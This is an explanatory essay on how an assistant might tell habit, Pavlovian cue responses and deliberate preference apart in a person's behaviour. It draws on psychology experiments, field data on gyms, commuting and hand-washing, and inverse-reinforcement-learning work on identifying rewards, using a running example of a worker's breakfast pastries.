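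How a response changes with practice can help an assistant tell Pavlovian bias from habit. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) had 103 people repeat a game version of the task over four weeks. The bias fell by half or more after the first session. Participants may have noticed that every cue for pressing had a counterpart for doing nothing, and so deduced answers instead of learning each one. In a second experiment, with 110 people, the cues changed more often and did not come in predictable sets, and much more of the bias remained. A habit should grow stronger with repetition, so a response that fades as someone comes to understand the situation is more likely to be Pavlovian.

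The reverse does not hold, because some Pavlovian responses get worse with training. The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described animals that learned to drop an object down a chute for food and later had trouble letting go of it. When only the cup moved, Hershberger's chicks learned to walk to the spot where they could eat, but then began turning toward the cup too soon and went back to chasing it.

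### Cues that affect other choices

In the go/no-go task, people learn about the cue and the response together, but in transfer experiments, subjects learn about them separately. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) describes a procedure in which a rat first learns that one tone comes before food pellets and another before sugar solution. Later, with no tones playing, it learns that one lever earns pellets and the other earns sugar. In the test, the tones play intermittently and the rat can press either lever, but neither earns a reward. The pellet tone makes it press the pellet lever more, an effect called specific transfer. Before the test, the rat had never pressed that lever while hearing the tone, so a practiced link between the two cannot explain the effect.

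A cue can also boost actions that lead to something other than what it signals, an effect called general transfer. In *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022) found that a signal for one food made rats work harder at an action that earned a different food. If people respond similarly, the smell of pastries might lead the worker to buy a yogurt she would otherwise have skipped. Her purchase would then be weaker evidence that she likes yogurt than the assistant might assume. *Dawn of the dread* (2026) reports that threatening scenes in virtual reality strengthened general transfer in people but not specific transfer, so her surroundings may matter in other ways too.

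Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether these effects depend on the reward's current value. Lingawi and colleagues found that general transfer disappeared once rats had eaten their fill, while specific transfer survived. Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, found that a full meal of one food did disrupt specific transfer. They suggest that eating so much of one food may dull the rat's response to its taste and smell as well as lowering its value.

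Human results mostly suggest that specific transfer persists even when people no longer want the food as much. In *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer effects in individuals with binge eating* (2023), participants who had eaten their fill of a very tasty food took this into account when no cue was present, pressing 5.85 times per trial for that food and 8.29 times for a plainer one. Yet a cue for the tasty food still raised its share of their presses, in people with and without binge eating. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (2026) nevertheless describes specific transfer as largely goal-directed. A cue might work by bringing a particular food to mind, but someone who then considered how much they currently wanted that food should not work harder for it if they were tired of it.

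This complicates the earlier test, in which the assistant had the worker choose an afternoon snack from a written list. The list removes both the familiar counter and the sight and smell of pastries, so if she picks fruit, either a habit or a Pavlovian response could explain her morning pastry. Testing her in an unfamiliar bakery would help separate the two, because it has the smell without the routine. Keeping the pastries out of sight at her usual counter one morning would also help, although the counter itself may be a cue for pastries by now.

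### Present need, wanting and liking

Pavlovian responses can lag behind an animal's needs, as when a food cue still works after a full meal, but they can also adjust to a new need before the animal has learned about it from experience. In the Dead Sea salt experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge raised rats that had never run short of salt. Occasionally, a metal stick came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting and learned to shrink from the stick. The researchers then injected them with chemicals that produce a severe craving for salt. The next time the stick appeared, the rats ran to it, jumped on it and gnawed at it, although no salt water followed.

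Every encounter with the stick had ended badly for the rats, so a cached value would have kept them away. They may once have been slightly short of salt and learned something from their ordinary feed, but they had never had a reason to approach this stick.

Planned actions sometimes lag behind changes in what a person or animal wants. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they did not favor the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening from too much wine. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon and felt nausea only when he saw it on the stalls. His plan relied on how much he used to value watermelon,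 even though the sight of it now made him nauseous. An assistant might likewise learn more from the worker's grimace at the tray than from an order she placed at her desk. But Dickinson's nausea, though it reflected his latest experience, was misleading about the watermelon because the wine had made him sick.

Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking helps to interpret the rats' approach. Liking is the pleasure of having something. Wanting, in his sense, is the pull of a reward or its cue, and it need not involve conscious desire. The two usually go together, but the rats wanted the stick even though it had only ever brought them disgust. Drugs can also separate them. When Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, a cue for sugar made rats press a lever much more, but the rats showed no more signs of pleasure when they tasted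 sugar. *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation* (2025) accordingly treats transfer as a fairly pure measure of wanting.

If the smell of baking draws the worker to the counter, the assistant has evidence that she wants a pastry in Berridge's sense, but weaker evidence that she will enjoy it. Whether wanting matters in itself is a separate question. Her account of how the pastry tasted would be better evidence of liking than whether she finished it, since people sometimes eat food they dislike, as they did with the stale popcorn.

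### An objection to the labels

The salt experiment does not fit neatly into the division between model-based and model-free control. The rats adjusted at once to a new need, which researchers usually take as a sign of model-based control. Steven Byrnes, who studies the neuroscience of motivation for its bearing on AI safety, attributes the change to an innate rule in the hypothalamus and brainstem that makes an animal pursue an expected salty taste when its body is short of salt. Planning a trip to the shops, by contrast, relies on a model of the world that the cortex has learned over a lifetime. Byrnes thinks that calling both model-based groups together processes that have almost nothing in common.

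Byrnes also thinks the labels "habitual" and "goal-directed" separate actions that belong together. In his view, the idea of buying candy and the idea of biting one's nails both come from the same learned model of the world, and a person acts on either one if it is appealing enough. After many trips to the candy shelf, walking there becomes appealing in itself, and the person may set off without thinking of candy. The habit still comes from the world model, but the person no longer has the consequences in mind. Byrnes is similarly skeptical of the distinction between Pavlovian and learned actions, because whether a reward depended on the animal's behavior is a fact about the experimenter's procedure and may not matter to the animal.

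Much of this is a theory of brain anatomy, which behavior alone cannot confirm or refute, and Byrnes considers experiments of this type hard to interpret. His account still distinguishes acting with an outcome in mind from acting without one, which is the difference that matters most to an assistant. But on his account, behavior can respond immediately to a change in need without being planned. If the worker skips dinner and heads straight for the pastries the next morning, she is hungry, but she may not have compared them with the fruit.

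## Finding habits in everyday records and in people's own explanations

Most tests that distinguish habit from hunger or a tempting smell need a laboratory or a well-timed change of taste. In daily life, an assistant usually has to rely on records of what the worker has done and on what she, or people who know her, say about why she did it.

### Behavior that follows its setting

If familiar situations trigger habits, an observer who knows the situation should be able to predict the behavior. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), Anastasia Buyalskaya, Colin Camerer and colleagues applied this idea to two sets of records. One contained more than 12 million check-ins at a North American gym chain. The other recorded whether hospital staff wearing electronic badges cleaned their hands on more than 40 million occasions when they entered or left a patient's room.

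The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person. For a gym member, the model estimated the chance of a visit on a given day from facts such as the weekday, the month, the days since the last visit and the number of visits in the past week, dropping any that did not help. The researchers then tested each model on days not used to fit it. The score was, in effect, how often the model gave a higher chance to a day the member went than to a day she did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. In an earlier version of the study, part of a doctoral thesis by Buyalskaya (2021), the average score for 30,110 members was 0.77.

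People who do something about equally often can differ in how predictably they do it. Two members went to the gym on ten and nine days in March 2018, but one had a predictability score above 0.9 and the other a score of 0.55. The cues also differed between people. For 76% of members, a visit became less likely the longer they had stayed away, but on Saturdays a visit was more likely for 36% and less likely for 29%. Among 3,124 hospital workers, the best predictor of whether they cleaned their hands was how often they had done so on their previous shift.

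The researchers fitted a curve to the growth in each person's predictability and dated the habit to when the curve reached 95% of its eventual level. Caltech's *no magic number for time it takes to form habits* gives averages of about six months for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing. The thesis gives a median of 211 days for the gym, but the curve fitted only 45% of members well, and the middle half of those took from 85 to 597 days. Counting repetitions instead of days does not give a rule either. At the average rate of attendance, 211 days include about 40 gym visits, whereas a hospital worker has about 50 opportunities to clean her hands in a single shift. The worker's 60 mornings therefore do not show whether she has formed a habit.

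Someone who behaves very predictably is probably not acting on a whim, but may simply like the activity. A gym member who loves the Monday class and plans her week around it is as predictable as one who drives there on Mondays without thinking. Buyalskaya acknowledges that the records don't measure automaticity, meaning whether people acted without deliberating, and treats predictable behaviors only as possible habits.

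The researchers therefore also looked for events that changed how rewarding a visit was. Using records from 7,355 members, they checked whether unusually good or bad weather affected attendance less after the estimated start of a person's habit than before it. They found no difference, a result they call tentative. However, the more predictable members responded less to a program that encouraged attendance, as expected if they had formed habits. Katherine Milkman, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who have reached this state are harder to divert from their routine. But a member who already goes as often as she wants also has little reason to respond. The program also made visits more rewarding, whereas a devaluation test would have made them less rewarding.

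Another drawback for an assistant is that such models work poorly when behavior hardly varies. For this reason, Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) left out members who went on fewer than 5% or more than 90% of days, as they explain in the supplement to the published paper, *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*. The same rule would exclude the worker, who took the pastry on 68 of 70 mornings, or 97%.

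### Computing habit strength from a log

Instead of looking for predictability, an assistant could calculate repetition strength directly. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, did this for toothbrushing with a variant of the earlier repetition rule:

H becomes H − d × H + g × (1 − H) × A × C

A again indicates whether the person performed the behavior, and C is 1 if its usual cue was present. The rates of loss and gain, d and g, are separate because habits seem to grow faster than they fade. The team recruited 40 people for one study and 79 for another, most of whom brushed their teeth less than dentists advise. They attached motion sensors to the toothbrushes, encouraged people to brush twice a day, and for about three weeks tried to predict whether each person would do so the next day.

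According to the published version, *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems*, the model that computed habit strength predicted toothbrushing better than people's survey answers did, but no better than simple summaries of their past brushing. This is unsurprising, because habit strength computed from repetition is also a summary of past behavior. Even a perfect forecast would not show whether people brushed out of habit or because they wanted clean teeth.

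The timing of a behavior may help identify habits better than a count alone. *Identifying App-Based Meditation Habits and the Associated Mental Health Benefits* reports that people who opened a meditation app at similar times on consecutive days were more likely to keep using it, even after accounting for how often and how long they had used it. But a regular free half hour could produce the same pattern without a habit. Timing would also be of little use in the worker's case, because she has breakfast at about the same time whatever she eats.

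### Commuters who lost their usual route

Records are more informative when something outside a person's control interrupts her routine. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel card records to find out what commuters did when the stations reopened. They studied 18,113 people who had taken the Underground on every normal working morning over four weeks and on at least one day of the strike.

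The researchers compared commuters affected by the strike with those who were not. Their strictest comparison included only the 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey every working day before the strike. A week after the stations reopened, the share traveling by a different route was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher among the affected commuters, depending on how the researchers defined "affected". They prefer the highest estimate, which counts everyone who departed from their usual journey during the strike as affected, because their other definitions miss some people who had to change. But people who changed their journey during the strike may have been more willing to change anyway. Counting only those whose usual station closed avoids much of this problem and gives an estimate of 2.6 points.

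The comparison rules out the simplest explanation of the earlier records, that every commuter repeated a route because it was the best one for her. After the strike, the old route was available again and nothing else about the network had changed, yet some people did not go back to it. Others had already been on their best route, or went back without having found a better one.

The switchers may have kept to their old routes before the strike because they were planning well with poor information, so the strike does not show that habit kept them there. The Underground map distorts distances so much that the correlation between distances on the map and on the ground is only 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 meters apart, but many people pay for the 20-second ride between them. The strike had a larger effect on commuters from areas where the map is more distorted, as one would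 expect if they had lacked information.

Ignorance does not explain why commuters had not experimented. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2015), the researchers calculated that a commuter who searched optimally would have avoided the most promising alternative only if trying it cost more than £380. They concluded that people stop searching once they have a route that is good enough. A habit that kept other routes from coming to mind could have the same result, and travel records cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

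A new habit probably doesn't explain the switching itself. Larcom and colleagues point out that two days is very short for a habit to form, and that many people alternated between routes before settling on one. One commuter who had always started from Sydenham tried Elverson Road during the strike, alternated for a while, and then stayed with Elverson Road. The repetition rule described earlier also suggests that two days is too short. With a learning rate of 0.1, two mornings on a new route would lower the old route's strength from about 1 to 0.81 and raise the new one's to only 0.19, so repetition would still favor the old route.

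An assistant can use the same reasoning if the cafeteria runs out of pastries for two days. If the worker keeps choosing fruit once pastries are back, she probably prefers it, because two mornings are too few to build a competing habit. If she returns to pastries, the assistant learns much less, since either a lasting preference or an old habit would explain her choice.

### Stale popcorn and the other hand

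Gym and travel records don't include what people thought of the outcome. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues measured this in 2011 in the popcorn experiments mentioned earlier, which Buyalskaya and colleagues consider among the best demonstrations of human insensitivity to a loss of reward. The researchers gave people either fresh or stale popcorn to eat while watching something on a screen, and also asked them to rate the strength of their habit of eating popcorn at the cinema on a seven-point scale.

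People with strong habits kept eating stale popcorn only in the cinema. In a meeting room, people with equally strong habits ate less popcorn when it was stale, as did people with weak or moderate habits in either place. If people with strong habits had simply liked popcorn, even when stale, they would have kept eating it in the meeting room too. The difference between the rooms does not rule out De Houwer's suggestion that they valued the ritual of eating popcorn at the cinema, because that ritual was absent in the meeting room.

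A second experiment bears more directly on that suggestion. In the cinema, some people had to eat with their non-dominant hand, and those with strong habits then ate less of the popcorn when it was stale. Switching hands changed the practiced movement but left the film, the seats and the smell the same, so the value of the ritual and any Pavlovian pull should have been much the same too. This is good evidence that taste had little effect on the practiced movement.

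The popcorn result is not conclusive, because using the non-dominant hand takes more effort. A person who places a small value on the ritual might accept bad popcorn when eating is easy but not when it is awkward. Participants also rated their own habits, and those who eat popcorn at every film probably differ from others in more than habit. An assistant could still use the same idea. If the worker stopped taking a pastry when she had to pick it up with tongs from the other end of the counter, habit would become a more likely explanation, provided the extra effort was too small to put off someone who wanted one.

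### More use can mean more welfare or less

Companies that run online platforms have far more detailed records than a cafeteria does, and often treat time spent as a sign of what users want. Melnikoff and colleagues mention that quitting social media was among the most popular New Year's resolutions of 2017, but that the rate of use did not change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens if a platform tries only to make its users happy but can observe only how much they use it. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl out of reach.

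In their model, an impulsive system and a reflective system share control of the user. Suppose she is watching short videos. The reflective system keeps her watching only while she is interested. During that time each video is worth v to her on average, and afterward videos are worth nothing. With every video she also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each video, she stays interested with probability q. Separately, each video has probability p of triggering the impulsive system, which starts the next one before the reflective system can react. She leaves when she has lost interest and the impulsive system does not act.

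In the simplest case, where the two probabilities are independent and the app is worth opening, the average number of videos she watches is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term is the number she wants to watch, and the second is the number she watches after losing interest. Her average net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Raising either q or p makes sessions longer. If v is greater than W, raising q also makes her better off, while raising p makes her worse off. The table shows this for v = 4 and W = 1.

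| Version of the app | q | p | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Both changes double her use, but one nearly triples her benefit and the other cuts it by more than half. More detailed records of session length would not help tell them apart, because both produce the same proportion of sessions of every length, from one video upward. A session's length is the sum of two independent random numbers, one governed by q and the other by p, so swapping the two probabilities does not change the distribution of the total.

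That she keeps opening the app doesn't settle the matter either. The reflective system decides whether to open it, and will do so as long as the expected net benefit is positive, which it is in all three versions. If q stays at 0.5 and p keeps rising, her average session grows to eight videos by the time p reaches about 0.86. Beyond that point the expected benefit is negative and she stops using the app. Until then, a platform that measured success by session length would have seen steady improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

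In the model, a forced pause after each video would tell the versions apart. If the pause worked perfectly, the reflective system would make every decision, and average use would fall from six videos to five in the version that holds her interest, but from six to two in the version that is hard to put down. A real pause would also annoy people who wanted to continue, so the difference would be less clear.

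The impulsive system in this model need not be a habit. It reacts to the video the user has just watched, even if she has never used the app before, so it is at least as close to a Pavlovian response as to a habit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective system's judgment is the right measure of welfare. Someone who also counted the impulsive system's enjoyment would calculate a smaller loss from the extra videos, but still couldn't infer that loss from session lengths.

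### How people explain their own habits

People can often say whether they enjoyed something, but they are less reliable about why they did it. Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood studied this in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (2022). In one study, college students repeatedly reported their coffee drinking and how they felt during their daily lives. In the other, online participants decided whether to help with a task. Habit strength predicted people's behavior at least as well as their inner states did. Yet when people explained their behavior, they emphasized inner states such as tiredness and mood, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

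Tiredness may well have influenced the coffee drinkers, but they overestimated its influence. Someone who drinks coffee at eight every morning is often tired at eight, so a feeling that merely accompanies the habit is easy to mistake for its cause.

A separate study in Buyalskaya's thesis matches a year of cafeteria purchases by 2,999 people at a university with their visits to the campus gym. People tended to choose slightly less healthy lunches on days when they had exercised in the morning, perhaps because they felt they had earned a treat. In a survey of 146 people at the university, 60% said they chose an unhealthy lunch because they were craving something, 31% because they felt down or stressed, and 24% because they had tired themselves out earlier in the day. But the survey did not ask specifically about days with exercise, and its list of reasons left out habit and rewards for exercise,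 which people could mention only by choosing "other."

People's reports of how much they do something are not very accurate either. Buyalskaya and colleagues describe a study that tracked 27 people's phone use for two weeks and found no correlation between how often people checked their phones and their scores on a questionnaire about problematic phone use. They also cite a review of about 52,000 people in which the correlation between reported and logged use of digital media was 0.38, so reported use accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. An assistant with access to a log should trust the log over the person's memory.

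Questions about how an action feels may work better than questions about its cause. The most common habit questionnaire has 12 items, such as whether the person does something without thinking. She can answer from what doing it is like, without knowing why she does it. When researchers had people think aloud while filling it in, only about 10% of the responses showed signs of difficulty. But a person may remember little about an action she performed while thinking about something else.

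The assistant's choice of question can therefore matter a great deal. In the earlier example, after the worker took a pastry on Monday, there was a 52% chance that she still wanted pastries and a 47% chance that she no longer did but had acted from habit. Suppose she says she was in the mood for one. If people say this 90% of the time when they wanted the pastry and 60% of the time when they acted from habit, the chance that she still wants pastries rises only to about 62%. If the assistant instead asks whether she enjoyed it, and people say yes 90% of the time when they did and 10% of the time when they did not, a yes raises the chance to about 91%. These percentages are invented, but the popcorn experiments give some reason to expect such a difference, since people in them admitted disliking the popcorn they went on eating.

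### How observers explain other people's behavior

An assistant could also ask the worker's colleagues, who have no need to defend her choices, but they may overlook habit too, as Mazar and Wood found people do when explaining others' behavior. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, examined when observers consider habit and when they assume others are planning.

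In the first experiment, 264 adults looked at a map and predicted which way someone would go between work and home. Some saw the person take the shortest available route twice, and others saw it eight times. Then a shorter route opened. After two repetitions, 94% of observers predicted that the person would take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% still did, so most observers in both groups assumed the person was planning. The difference shows that repetition had some influence on the predictions, though observers could have inferred that the person liked the old route, not that the person was acting from habit.

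That assumption may be too generous. Gershman and colleagues cite research in which people practiced a route through a virtual maze nine times, and most then overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. Navigating a virtual maze is only loosely comparable to commuting, and Gershman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people attribute behavior to habit as often as they should.

When the experimenters then revealed that the person had ignored the shortcut, 43% of participants who had seen two repetitions and 57% of those who had seen eight mentioned habit or routine in explaining why. So people can explain behavior by habit, but often do so only when planning doesn't explain what they see.

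Mentioning habit also changes their predictions. The researchers told 51 people that a habit might get in the way of taking the shortcut, and asked how likely someone was to take it after anything from 5 to 100 days of commuting. Most expected more habitual behavior after more days, with an average rank correlation of 0.57, although the predicted chance leveled off at around one half. When another 33 people answered without any mention of habit, the correlation was 0.06, not significantly different from zero. An assistant may therefore have to mention habit for a colleague to consider it, though the suggestion could influence her answer.

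People were much more ready to expect habits in small movements. In a second set of experiments, they read about a man starting a new job who had been warned that his office door would jam if he turned the knob counterclockwise. They predicted what he would do on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if the knobs at his home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counterclockwise. In the second case, observers thought he was slightly more likely to jam the door than to heed the warning.

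Other people read that he had in fact jammed the door and trapped a coworker for the day. When the movement matched his practice at home, 32 of 41 people attributed it to habit, while 27 called it an accident when it did not match. They also blamed him less when it matched, with average ratings of 48 out of 100 compared with 69. In a follow-up, people who attributed the movement to habit blamed him less than those who called it an accident. This gives people a reason to describe their own harmful actions as habits, so an assistant should be more cautious about such explanations when the person could be blamed.

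Observers also rated the man less likely to turn the knob the right way when he was preoccupied with a meeting (54) than when he was focused (67). When he was preoccupied, they blamed him about ten points less for getting it wrong. This matches laboratory findings that people rely less on planning when they have something else to keep in mind.

Speed had a larger effect on predictions. When the man had practiced the wrong movement at home, the average prediction was 33 if he turned the knob immediately and 64 if he hesitated first, but hesitation made no difference to how much observers blamed him. The researchers suggest that once people knew he had turned it the wrong way, they attributed the mistake to habit however long he had taken. Gershman and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which observers took a quick decision as a sign that the person was certain. A colleague who sees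 the worker reach for a pastry without hesitating may therefore conclude either that she isn't thinking about it or that she is sure she wants one.

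## Inferring reward when several controllers share the behavior

The assistant still has to estimate what a pastry is worth to the worker from what her colleagues, her purchase log and her own account suggest. The planner-only model doesn't account for habit. Adding a second controller is easy, but the assistant then has to estimate both her reward and the share of her choices that come from habit, often from only one set of choices.

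### Two explanations for ten breakfasts

Let d be the worth of the pastry minus the worth of the fruit. With two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes

P(pastry) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

If β is 5 instead of the earlier 10, the worker's choices are noisier. The reward difference that best fits her choosing the pastry on 8 of 10 mornings then doubles to ln 4 / 5, or about 0.28 in the pastry's favor, but the pastry is actually worth 0.6 less than the fruit.

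Economists use the same formula but explain the noise differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of econometrics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. In the econometric version, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the analyst cannot see everything they see. The worker may have taken fruit on two mornings because she had already eaten something sweet at home. This explanation of the noise is more believable, but it doesn't change the estimate of 0.28.

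Now suppose that habit decides on a fraction w of mornings and always takes the pastry, while her planner decides on the rest. (Here w is the share of habit, whereas in the two-step task it was the weight on planning.) Then

P(pastry) = w + (1 − w) × P_planner(pastry)

With the true difference of −0.6, her planner takes the pastry only 4.7% of the time. If w is 0.79, the overall probability that she takes it is 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.047, or about 80%. Both models therefore give the same probability to every sequence of ten choices, so we can't tell the models apart from these choices alone. Watching for another year would not help if the share stayed at 80%. Many other combinations of w and the difference fit equally well.

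| Pastry's worth minus fruit's | How often the planner takes the pastry | Share of habit needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| +0.28 | 80% | 0 |
| +0.10 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| −0.20 | 27% | 0.73 |
| −0.60 | 5% | 0.79 |
| −1.00 | 1% | 0.80 |

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) provides a precise way to describe such ambiguity. It defines a behavioral model as a function from reward functions to policies and examines which reward changes leave the policy the same. For the planner-only model of breakfast with a known β, the only such change is adding the same amount to the rewards of both foods, which is harmless. If w is 1, every change leaves the policy the same, so behavior contains no information about reward. If w is known and below 1, behavior in principle determines the difference in reward between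 the foods, as it does for a pure planner.

In practice, it may determine the difference very poorly when the habit is strong, even if the assistant knows exactly how strong. With w fixed at 0.79, she takes the pastry on 80.0% of mornings if it is worth 0.6 less than the fruit and on 79.1% if it is worth 1.0 less. The assistant would have to watch thousands of breakfasts to tell these two cases apart, because her planner makes only about one choice in five and nearly always picks the fruit in both.

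### Orders placed away from the counter

To do better, the assistant needs choices that habit affects differently. Suppose the cafeteria lets people order the next day's breakfast online. The worker does this on ten evenings, with no counter or tray in front of her, and picks fruit nine times.

If the planner-only estimate of +0.28 is right, she should pick fruit 20% of the time, so the probability of nine fruits and one pastry in any particular order is 0.2⁹ × 0.8, or about four in ten million. If the pastry is worth 0.6 less than fruit and habit doesn't affect her online choices, she should pick fruit 95.3% of the time, and the probability is 0.953⁹ × 0.047, or about 3%. Her choices are therefore about 75,000 times as likely under the stale-habit explanation.

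That figure overstates the case for the habit explanation, because it relies on a planner-only estimate made before the online orders came in. An assistant that assumes she only plans could instead use all 20 choices, 9 of which were pastries, and conclude that the two foods are worth almost the same to her (a difference of −0.04). The habit explanation is then favored by about 200 to one over all 20 choices, which is still strong evidence against a planner with one fixed preference. An assistant that knew neither her reward nor the share of habit could fit both. It would estimate the difference at −0.44 and the share of habit at 0.78, not far from the true values of −0.6 and 0.79.

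This inference depends on habit having no influence on online orders. If the website opens with a button for repeating the last order, someone who ordered fruit nine times may have chosen it once and then repeated the order eight times.

### Ordering ahead may express a different preference

A defender of the planner-only model can object that the worker wants different things on the two occasions, and more data of the same kind cannot answer this objection. A warm pastry with coffee at eight in the morning is a different good from a pastry chosen the evening before on a full stomach. Suppose the pastry is worth 0.28 more than the fruit at the counter and 0.44 less when she orders ahead. This explanation predicts that she chooses the pastry 80% of the time at the counter and 10% of the time when ordering ahead. The habit explanation, with its two fitted numbers, predicts the same rates, so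 the odds between the two are exactly one to one. The earlier figure of 75,000 to one depends on the assumption that ordering ahead reveals the same preference with the habit removed.

Psychologists and economists have long known of choices that change with delay and have nothing to do with practice. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, a study that first circulated in 2018, models a dieter who chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The dieter has two reward functions. System 1, which is fast and automatic, gives the donut 1 and the kale 0. System 2, which deliberates, gives the donut −1 and the kale 1, because it includes the diet. System 2 makes the choice but pays a cost for overruling System 1:

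value of an action = r₂(action) − ψ × (r₁(System 1's favorite) − r₁(action))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, and ψ measures how heavily self-control is penalized. The donut's value is −1 and the kale's is 1 − ψ, so the dieter takes the kale only if ψ is at most 2.

Delay changes the dieter's choice because the two systems discount the future at different rates. In the study's main simulation, System 1 multiplies a reward by 0.6 for each step of delay, System 2 multiplies it by 0.99, and ψ is 5. If the snacks are immediate, choosing kale gains System 2 two units of reward at a control cost of 5, so the dieter takes the donut. If both snacks are two steps away, the gain is 1.96 and the control cost falls to 1.80, so the dieter picks kale. A dieter like this would eat pastries at the counter and order fruit in advance, as the worker does, without having formed a habit.

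Peysakhovich then tested what an observer would infer. The simulated dieters walked around a grid that contained a donut and a kale smoothie, and eating either one ended the walk. When they started far enough away, they took a detour around the donut to reach the kale. When they started next to the donut, they ate it. The observing program was given 50 walks with very little noise, along with the true discount rates. A planner-only version still inferred that the dieters wanted donuts, because it could not otherwise explain why they ate the nearby ones. An assistant built on this version, if it could give a dieter either a donut or nothing, would give the donut and make the dieter worse off by System 2's standard.

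A program with the right model of the two systems recovered that only System 1 liked donuts. But including two systems in the model did not guarantee a correct inference, even when the person had two systems. In one version of the dieter, System 1 assumes that it will get its way in future, so even approaching the donut and turning back carries a penalty, and the dieter stays well away from it. In the other, System 1 anticipates that System 2 will step in later, and the dieter passes one step away from the donut. A program built for the first dieter drew the wrong conclusion about the second, though a program built for the second still got the first dieter's order of preferences right.

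Both systems plan ahead using their own reward functions, so neither is a habit. If the donut stopped being sweet, System 1 would immediately stop pursuing it. Peysakhovich suggests that a model-free learner could explain System 1's preferences, but leaves learning out of the simulation. The study shows that a planner-only assistant can be badly wrong about someone with two controllers, but not that an assistant could infer someone's reward from behavior driven by an outdated habit.

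The assistant could tell a habit from a pull toward immediate rewards by varying the place and the delay separately. It could ask the worker at the counter what she wants tomorrow, and take some online orders for delivery within minutes. If delay matters, she will choose pastries for immediate delivery wherever she is. If the counter triggers her choice, she will choose pastries there and fruit elsewhere, whatever the delay. The second result would not rule out the smell of baking as a cause, or the possibility that she simply prefers pastries when she is near them.

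### Estimating the bias along with the preference

An assistant can use the data to compare several explanations of a person's behavior. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) gave a program a range of hypothetical people who differed in what they liked, what they believed, how noisily they chose and whether they overvalued immediate rewards. The program used Bayes' rule to find which combinations of these factors best explained where someone went to eat.

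In one case, a person ended up at a donut store on two outings and at a vegetarian cafe on one. Under a program that allowed only noise, the inferred preference was for donuts, and the cafe visit was a mistake. The broader program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, because the routes made sense for someone who set out for the cafe and gave in to temptation when passing the donuts. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people similar routes, along with earlier signs that the traveler liked the cafe. The participants gave their highest rating to the explanation that the traveler had given in to temptation or taken a longer route to avoid it.

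A probability of 0.59 is barely better than a coin toss. That is appropriate with three outings and several unknowns, and a program that reported 0.95 would have been relying on an unstated assumption. But the result depends on the program's list of biases including the right one. If the program had been applied to the worker's behavior, it could have explained her pastries by temptation, ignorance or noise, but not by a habit formed over 60 mornings.

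Steinhardt and Evans argue in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that leaving out the true explanation of behavior can do more damage than uncertainty does. They imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last one. A rational person who faced only a small penalty for each day of waiting would write the paper on the first day or not at all. After Alice has relaxed for six days, a program that assumes noisy planning assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A program that also allows for procrastination never does. Once Alice finishes, the first program attributes all nine days to noise and returns roughly to its starting estimate of how much she cares.

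A program can predict behavior accurately and still infer the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A program that infers that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A program that identifies the goal but gets some detail of the plan wrong may predict fewer days correctly. Similarly, the assumption that the worker always wants the pastry correctly predicts what she does on 68 of her 70 mornings (97%), but it is wrong about what she wants on all of the last ten.

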